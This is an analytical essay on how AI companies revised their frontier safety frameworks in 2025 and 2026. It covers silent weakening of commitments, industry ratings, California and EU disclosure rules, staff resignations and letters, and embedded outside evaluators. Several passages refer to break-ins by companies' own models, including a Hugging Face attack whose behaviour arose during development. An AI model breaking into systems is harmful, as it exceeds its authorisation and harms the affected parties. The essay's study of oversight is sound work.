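The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, which helps outsiders a little, although Anthropic notes that its previous report already did this. It also lets different outside reviewers read different sections, so no single reviewer has to see the whole argument. These rules matter more as Anthropic keeps more of its evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

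### Learning or retreat?

Both readings of this history are partly right. Staff did find that some rules were badly worded or couldn't be measured, and Karnofsky objected to the old policy a year before Anthropic replaced it, so version 3.0 was not a last-minute escape. But he objected because he saw that the rules would soon require a pause he thought unwise. In that sense, Anthropic learned that it did not want to keep its promise. Readers and outside critics got clearer wording and possibly a stronger role for the Trust, but neither change forced the company to delay anything.

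Dated drafts and Board papers would help separate the two explanations. The May 2025 amendment looks like learning if it began with a new analysis of how models get stolen, and like retreat if it began with a list of requirements that the company could not meet in time. Anthropic could also publish how each new model measures up against the old thresholds. If models regularly crossed those but stayed below the new ones, readers would know what the revisions had achieved. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November to publish an analysis of where the company stands against its policy (ETV Bharat carried his statement), and that analysis would be a good place to include the comparison.

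Another sign of learning would be a company strengthening a rule it found too weak, even at a significant sacrifice. Anthropic's recent delay to pretraining comes close, although it happened outside the policy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This supports Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic had neglected ordinary security. It also weakens the argument against one company slowing down alone, since Anthropic did so briefly and its safety work benefited, though a pause of years would be a much harder test.

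At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while recommending 60 to 90 days. As in version 3.0, the company recommends more than it promises. If competition is the reason for the gap, Anthropic should close it as its rivals commit to similar limits. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all supported Amodei's call to slow down, so it may soon be possible to test that explanation.

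## Are frameworks getting stronger across the industry?

Anthropic explains its revisions more fully than most developers, so its history may not be typical. Two studies cover the wider industry. One scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from older high-risk industries, and the other traced how individual commitments changed between versions. Together they suggest companies are adding many new commitments while weakening most of the old ones they change. Neither study measures what critics contributed, and published ratings over time show only faint signs that companies fill the gaps raters point out.

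### How the frameworks scored in 2025

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, and 100% if it described it in exemplary detail. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

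Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so these scores are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is safe. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the 2026 rewrite.

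The team also calculated that a company matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would have a combined score of 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median 20%. A company could close much of that gap by adopting G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. In risk analysis, the combined score was only 39%. Companies may still have to invent good ways to measure AI's risks, whereas they can borrow governance structures from banks and airlines.

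This makes it harder for a company to claim that stronger commitments are impractical, but it doesn't refute the claim. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Such companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to trigger them.

The scores also depend on the raters' decision to measure whether a framework contains a practice, so a company could earn points for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch's scorecard, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

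Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders red-team its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. In September, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also began letting deployment decisions take into account how much risk its model adds beyond that from competitors' models. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards, because neither had explained these changes.

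### Tracing each commitment

Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined that complaint quantitatively in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy in which the company described its changes. Seven had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which contained 710 commitments in all.

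For each pair, Zhu listed every commitment in the older version and looked for its counterpart in the newer one, even if the company had reworded it or moved it to another section. Zhu then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments found only in the newer version as additions.

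A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, Google DeepMind materially weakened a commitment when it went from saying it "will" update its safety cases to saying they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" also counted as material, because the list defines what the rule covers, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" did not.

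Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account identified the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, the company had partly announced it. Otherwise the change was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

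- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The company announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which counts the partly announced ones, is 58 ÷ 86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which does not count them, is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

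Anthropic announced the end of its unilateral pledge to pause training and explained the change at length. It only partly announced that it had dropped the rule requiring new evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective scale, because it described the new schedule for risk reports without mentioning the old trigger. One of the changes it did not announce was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's account of the revision was therefore incomplete, even at about 14,000 words. Zhu's rules exclude commentary by individual employees, so Holden Karnofsky's essay defending the rewrite would not count.

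### What changed, company by company

Across the eight revisions for which a company published an account, 30% of material changes were not announced at all, and about a third were only partly announced. The strict measure counts both groups as silent changes, for a total of 64%, while the lenient measure counts only the first.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
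|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
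| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

In 75% of the material changes that Zhu traced, excluding additions, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single company.

Meta's revision of April 2026 looks quite different from Anthropic's. Meta added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of its old ones than it weakened. But it used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and now it can release one if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta stated this plainly in its changelog. The change may matter more than most of the additions, but counting only the additions would miss it.

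Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has the best record in the table. The company strengthened more old commitments than it weakened, and it had the lowest silent revision rate on both measures, though its account was only 358 words long. But it fully announced none of its six weakenings, compared with eight of its ten strengthenings.

Across the industry, too, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference was in this direction in every revision except Anthropic's first, or seven of the eight. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. People writing a changelog may leave out weakenings simply because they are proudest of what they added.

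On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as the subject of a strengthening, but for weakenings they less often made clear which way the rule had moved. OpenAI did not mention one of its weakenings at all. It had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, but by version 2 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers the change.

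### Does weaker wording make a worse framework?

The 75% figure does not show that frameworks are getting worse, because it excludes additions, which Zhu counted separately. With additions included, companies made about 480 material changes, of which about 48% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 52% strengthened or added one. This more favourable calculation is also misleading, because a new promise to "consider" something counts as much as the loss of a promise to stop training. Replacing one rule with a quite different one may also be counted as both a removal and an addition.

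Some of the weaker commitments are probably better rules, possibly including Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations. A commitment might also become more binding when a company moves it to another document. Anthropic moved its commitment to security audits into the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses for SB 53, although the new wording is vaguer. But Zhu found only eight such moves, so they hardly affect the total.

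Zhu's coding rules also bias the results slightly towards weakening. If a company made one part of a commitment stronger and another part weaker, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the weakened share falls from 75% to 70%, so the basic result still holds.

The coding is a bigger concern. A Claude model helped with the first round, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. No other person coded the documents independently. In later checks, Zhu had language models recode the entries and re-examined those where they disagreed. These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. It therefore deserves more trust than the lenient rate, and the direction of the changes deserves more still.

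Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Their coding largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and the direction of those changes, but often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Anthropic makes Claude, so the coding might conceivably have been lenient towards Anthropic's policy. There is no obvious sign of this in the results, where Anthropic's 2026 rewrite has the most weakened commitments.

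The rate also depends on how finely a researcher divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. A reader following a framework section by section would therefore miss less than one looking for a single commitment, though both would miss a lot.

### Did ratings lead companies to fill the gaps?

Raters hope companies will improve in order to look responsible. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. None of the cited works is about AI, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is about contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents. The best available test of whether companies are improving is to compare successive editions of the same ratings.

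SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow, in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. The grades were out of 5, and *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes every company as far from the "strong" level, which began above 4. When SaferAI rated the companies again in July 2025, using the 65 criteria, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than before. The first ratings had counted published research and reports on individual models, while the second covered only the frameworks, so the lower scores don't show that the two companies got worse.

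The July and December 2025 scores are easier to compare. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21%, and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Anthropic and Meta had not published new versions in between, so a one-point difference probably comes from the raters. xAI had published a weaker framework, but its score fell only one point more than theirs. Five months is also a short time for a rating to change anything.

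The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. The first edition's grades come from *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the later grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
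|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |

The early improvement could be a sign that ratings work, but companies could also have raised their grades by telling the raters about things they already did. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Greater disclosure would still be a useful effect of the index, since the public learned more, but it would not mean that the companies' frameworks had improved.

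The overall grades are also a poor guide to the frameworks, which account for only 4 of the 37 indicators. For the 2026 edition, seven experts gave the grades using their own weights, and the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents. OpenAI's lower grade may therefore have little to do with its framework, which had not changed since April 2025.

A better test is whether companies filled specific gaps. Raters have repeatedly asked for thresholds that outsiders can measure, but Google DeepMind removed one of its few numbers. Its threshold for automated research used to refer to progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, and now refers only to "historical rates". In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it has explained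 in numbers what it means by doubling the pace of progress. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking all top four companies for more measurable thresholds.

Companies have not filled the main governance gaps either. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance in 2025, partly because outsiders couldn't tell who made its decisions. After version 3.1, the institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without executive approval. Meta scored 0% for internal audit, and after its 57 additions the institute still recommended that the company set up ways to audit its framework.

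Google DeepMind's changelog is the best candidate for an improvement due to ratings. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues complained that companies were weakening commitments without publishing changelogs. Google DeepMind had described version 3.0 in an announcement, but four months after the complaint it included an itemised list of changes in version 3.1. The list fits the complaint, but Google DeepMind did not credit it, and European rules on revision, described below, are at least as likely a cause. xAI revised its framework twice after the same complaint, on December 30, 2025 and June 30, 2026, and Zhu found no account of either revision. A list of changes takes little effort to write, so xAI's failure to publish one counts against the idea that bad ratings are enough to shame a company into easy improvements.

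The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, yet Meta's grade rose in the same edition. A company can evidently earn credit for adding detail while giving up one of its most demanding promises, which is a problem for anyone who hopes grades will make companies compete to strengthen their frameworks.

Existing data would allow a better test. Stelling and colleagues published a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, and Zhu published the text of each commitment before and after revision. Researchers could check whether companies that later revised their frameworks were more likely to strengthen the commitments that Stelling and colleagues had marked down. They would have to account for very weak commitments having more room to improve, and separate the effect of the suggestions from that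 of new legal requirements, since the two often overlap.

### What companies must explain by law

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Two legal regimes already regulate revisions. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define the term. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework has changed, and give the update to the EU AI Office within five business days.

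Zhu argues that both rules allow too much vagueness. A company can justify changing its framework without listing every commitment that changed. It could probably satisfy the EU's requirement by writing something like "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", without specifying which requirements changed or by how much. Zhu wants developers to list each material change and its direction.

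Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% before and 67% after, so companies did not become more open. This is weak evidence about the law, because only three revisions came before it and five after. SB 53 may not apply to all five, since Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and may not have been required to justify version 3.0.

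Anthropic publishes a changelog that describes four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, but Zhu could not find the first three on the website that hosts the current one. Readers therefore can't check the changes Anthropic reports against the earlier texts.

xAI's revision of June 2026 could be a clearer test of SB 53. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published explanation. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification that Zhu missed. But if the duty to justify a modification doesn't apply to a revision of this size, it is hard to see when it would.

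A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken its promises. Microsoft used to promise that it would explicitly discuss how to improve its framework once every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, the same interval as in the EU Code. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the new interval was longer. According to the independence view, the law can stop voluntary promises from drifting, but in this case Microsoft's promise may have drifted towards the legal minimum.

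### Why unlisted changes are hard to criticise

Critics can't object to a change they haven't noticed. In March 2025, Meta replaced the published file of its framework without changing the version number. The old text covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the new text dropped those that would only match them. Two people discussing "version 1.1" could have read different rules without realising it.

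An unlisted change can also weaken the other forms of criticism. An employee who remembers a deleted rule may file a compliance complaint about a commitment that no longer exists. An auditor who works only from the current text will treat the weaker rule as the standard and may find the company fully compliant. Raters who do not check for new versions may keep crediting a company for a promise it has withdrawn. If someone finds the change months later, the company may already have released a model under the new rule, too late for an objection to affect that decision.

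The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. When Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes. Under the strict measure, two of those would count as silent for a reader who had only the changelog and the updates page. Someone still has to read a redline carefully to judge which edits matter and whether they make a rule stronger or weaker. But a company can produce one in a few minutes, and it would save outside critics from comparing the two versions by hand.

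## Do resignations, open letters and staff campaigns change frameworks?

Employees who get nowhere with internal channels can resign in public, sign an open letter or organise with colleagues. People at AI companies did all three in 2024 and again, on a larger scale, in 2026. Their campaigns helped win better protection for critics and may have helped outside evaluators get more access. There is no public evidence that the campaigns changed a capability threshold or a required safeguard in any framework.

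### What staff asked for in 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and less than two weeks later its board created a Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have been a response to the criticism, but it may also have been created because OpenAI was starting to train its next major model. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so OpenAI lost an internal critic.

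The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements broke out the same month. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
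- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI released former employees from their exit terms and later that year published its policy for staff complaints. In October, Anthropic added its promise about non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy. That promise is the closest match in either year between a staff demand and a framework's text. But Anthropic did not credit the letter, and the scandal at OpenAI gave every developer a reason to distance itself from such clauses. No company is known to have accepted the last demand.

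The demands that succeeded were about how companies treat critics. Meeting them took some effort and exposed the companies to embarrassment but did not delay a model.

### Sharma's resignation and the July letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises and wrote that he had seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit.

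Fifteen days after Sharma's announcement, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. His resignation is a poor test of whether resignations work, because Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year and Sharma had not publicly asked Anthropic to keep the pledge or change any other rule. His public warning was general, so it gave executives no specific request to accept or refuse.

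Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

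It would therefore be misleading to say that executives who later endorsed pacing gave in to the signatories. The letter may still have influenced them by showing how many of their researchers would accept slower progress, which matters to a company worried about losing researchers to a faster rival.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September, he announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway, because they believed no rival would be as careful.

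Unusually, senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the internal review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were.

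Hubinger's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, which rated the catastrophic risk from its misaligned models as low. Anthropic was assessing its existing models, while Hubinger was predicting what any developer's AI might do over ten years. But his statement raises the question of which rule in the framework would make Anthropic stop before building much more capable models if it has no plan for aligning them. Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations.

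Coxon told his colleagues little they did not already know. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. If his resignation influenced Anthropic's leaders, it probably did so through publicity. Outsiders learned that people responsible for Anthropic's safety research shared his fears.

The same article reports that employees at several companies then urged their executives to pause development until adequate safeguards existed. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12, a few days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support.

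### Staff groups and the October firings

Some employees wanted a more lasting form of pressure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two or three days after Coxon resigned. It began as an informal project to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". A group like this could be harder for managers to dismiss than a single employee known for raising doubts.

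By October, OpenAI staff were claiming some results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Such laws could change frameworks indirectly by exposing them to outside checks.

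OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but denied that it decided the company's positions. A spokesperson said those positions ultimately depended on what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. Curi's sources close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

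On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. All three had worked on safety, according to Boise State Public Radio. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to let evaluators work inside the company.

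Outsiders can't tell whether the three employees OpenAI fired broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or whether their opinions played a part. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators, who will miss more if they hear only cautious answers.

### Demands and responses

The table shows what companies had done by early December 2026. Their actions fit the demands, but in most cases nobody has shown that the demand caused the action.

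| Demand | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| End contracts that prevent criticism about risks (2024) | OpenAI released former staff from exit terms. Anthropic added a promise to its policy. | Changed practice at OpenAI, changed framework text at Anthropic |
| Let staff raise concerns anonymously, including with an independent expert body (2024) | OpenAI and Anthropic published reporting policies with anonymous channels, but no guaranteed route to such a body. | Changed practice, in part |
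| Protect people who publish confidential risk information as a last resort (2024) | No company is known to have agreed. | Nothing |
| Develop tools to pace automated AI research (July 2026, addressed to the US government) | Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing. | Public promise |
| Pause until safeguards are adequate (September 2026) | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused some training after incidents. | Changed practice, well short of the demand |
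| Hold companies to their safety commitments (September 2026) | Anthropic admitted evaluators from METR. OpenAI agreed to narrower assessments. | Changed practice |
| Stop resisting regulation (OpenAI staff, 2026) | Brockman dropped a donation, and OpenAI backed two state bills. | Changed practice, outside the framework |

No response to the 2026 demands has changed a framework's text. Anthropic's current policy predates Coxon's resignation, and OpenAI does not appear to have finished its rewrite. Revisions may follow, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The Straits Times reports that Amodei said one of these measures, the 14-day wait before new models help to improve later ones, could grow longer. Until Anthropic writes such measures into its policy, a compliance reviewer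 would have no rule for checking whether the company follows them.

### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

Amodei (2026) made the most concrete promise of the autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

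Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it matters where evaluators work. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so even excellent tests of the final version would have come too late.

Anthropic has installed evaluators, naming the consultancy Accenture first even though the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone with other significant business with the developer. METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that METR's access had begun.

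Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can no longer veto what METR publishes about its findings. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR probably had to bargain for these terms.

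Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise, through four agreements (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will send six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Amodei had proposed continuing access, but these pilots are temporary and have agreed subjects. Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods, and Apollo had not said when it would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

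Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an engineer still cannot warn an evaluator without her employer knowing, even though she may be the person the evaluator most needs to hear from.

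Korbak called Altman's original pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered everything it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Protecting it is a real obstacle, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a developer can give evaluators a good deal more than OpenAI has so far.

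### What else could explain the changes

The July incidents could have caused both the protests and the companies' responses, so the short time between the researcher's resignation, his colleagues' support and the chief executive's response, all within a week, doesn't show that staff pressure worked. Coxon said the Hugging Face hack had increased his fears. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting slower progress: the same attack and how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development. He did not list pressure from staff.

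Several of the changes also began before Coxon resigned. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on August 18, and Anthropic disclosed its pauses on August 31. On July 28, METR published a proposal on the access outsiders would need to investigate misaligned behaviour, so the general idea behind embedded evaluators did not come from Coxon. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its proposals.

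Staff pressure could have started earlier. Nolan reports that the two companies paused training partly in response to the growing concern that produced the July letter. The companies linked the pauses to incidents and test results. Both accounts could be true, since employees are much more likely to persuade a company to act on their concerns shortly after a break-in.

Financial motives are harder to account for because they conflicted. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, and OpenAI was preparing one. A company about to sell shares wants to look trustworthy, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a marketing ploy before the offering among the common readings of Amodei's essay. But investors also want growth, so calling for slower progress is an odd way to attract them. The offerings explain the new promises better than the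 delay to pretraining.

Politics probably mattered more to OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. ITPro interprets OpenAI's announcement as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, because it mentioned its commitments under the White House Accord, but OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" those commitments. California's lawsuit became public at about the same time, but it is unlikely to have started the process, because Transluce had announced its agreement by November 13 and must have negotiated the terms before then.

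Comparing companies provides weak evidence that incidents had more effect than protest. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the July letter, and a Google DeepMind researcher was among those who spoke out in September, but neither company appears to have announced embedded evaluators. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own models. However, the best-known dissenters also came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of incidents from the effect of protest.

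Brockman's cancelled donation is the best evidence for staff influence. Researchers had openly made this specific demand, and a break-in at Hugging Face would not by itself give him a reason to stop funding a political group. Amodei also adopted the letter's phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to its website, but he had signed the letter and may have agreed with it all along.

### Leaving or staying

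Coxon's resignation started an international discussion, which no comment on a draft risk report could have done. Representative Ro Khanna called the researchers' warnings a wake-up call for Congress and proposed a federal AI regulator. But by resigning, Coxon gave up the chance to read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports, comment on them before executives decide, or notice that a planned test had not taken place. His knowledge of the company will also go out of date as it trains new models.

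Resigning makes more sense for someone who wants a new law than for someone who wants a better threshold in a safety framework. Lawmakers can act on a general warning from a credible person, but improving a threshold requires detailed knowledge of what current models can do, and much of that knowledge is confidential.

Mishkin acknowledged that some employees might want to leave but asked those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". That leverage can be considerable because top researchers are scarce. Companies have offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers. Hubinger and Marks showed that, at Anthropic at least, senior staff could endorse a resigning colleague's warnings and keep their jobs. They may have had more influence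 than Coxon, since they can speak in public and still examine the company's safety arguments from inside.

Employees can also argue on moral grounds that they should stay, because if the most careful people leave, less careful ones will build the technology. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its own existence. But this argument could justify staying whatever the company does, just as fear of less responsible rivals could justify building almost anything. An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model after its own reviewers had rejected the safety case. Like a company with an if-then commitment, she would then be tempted to rewrite the condition when it was close to being met.

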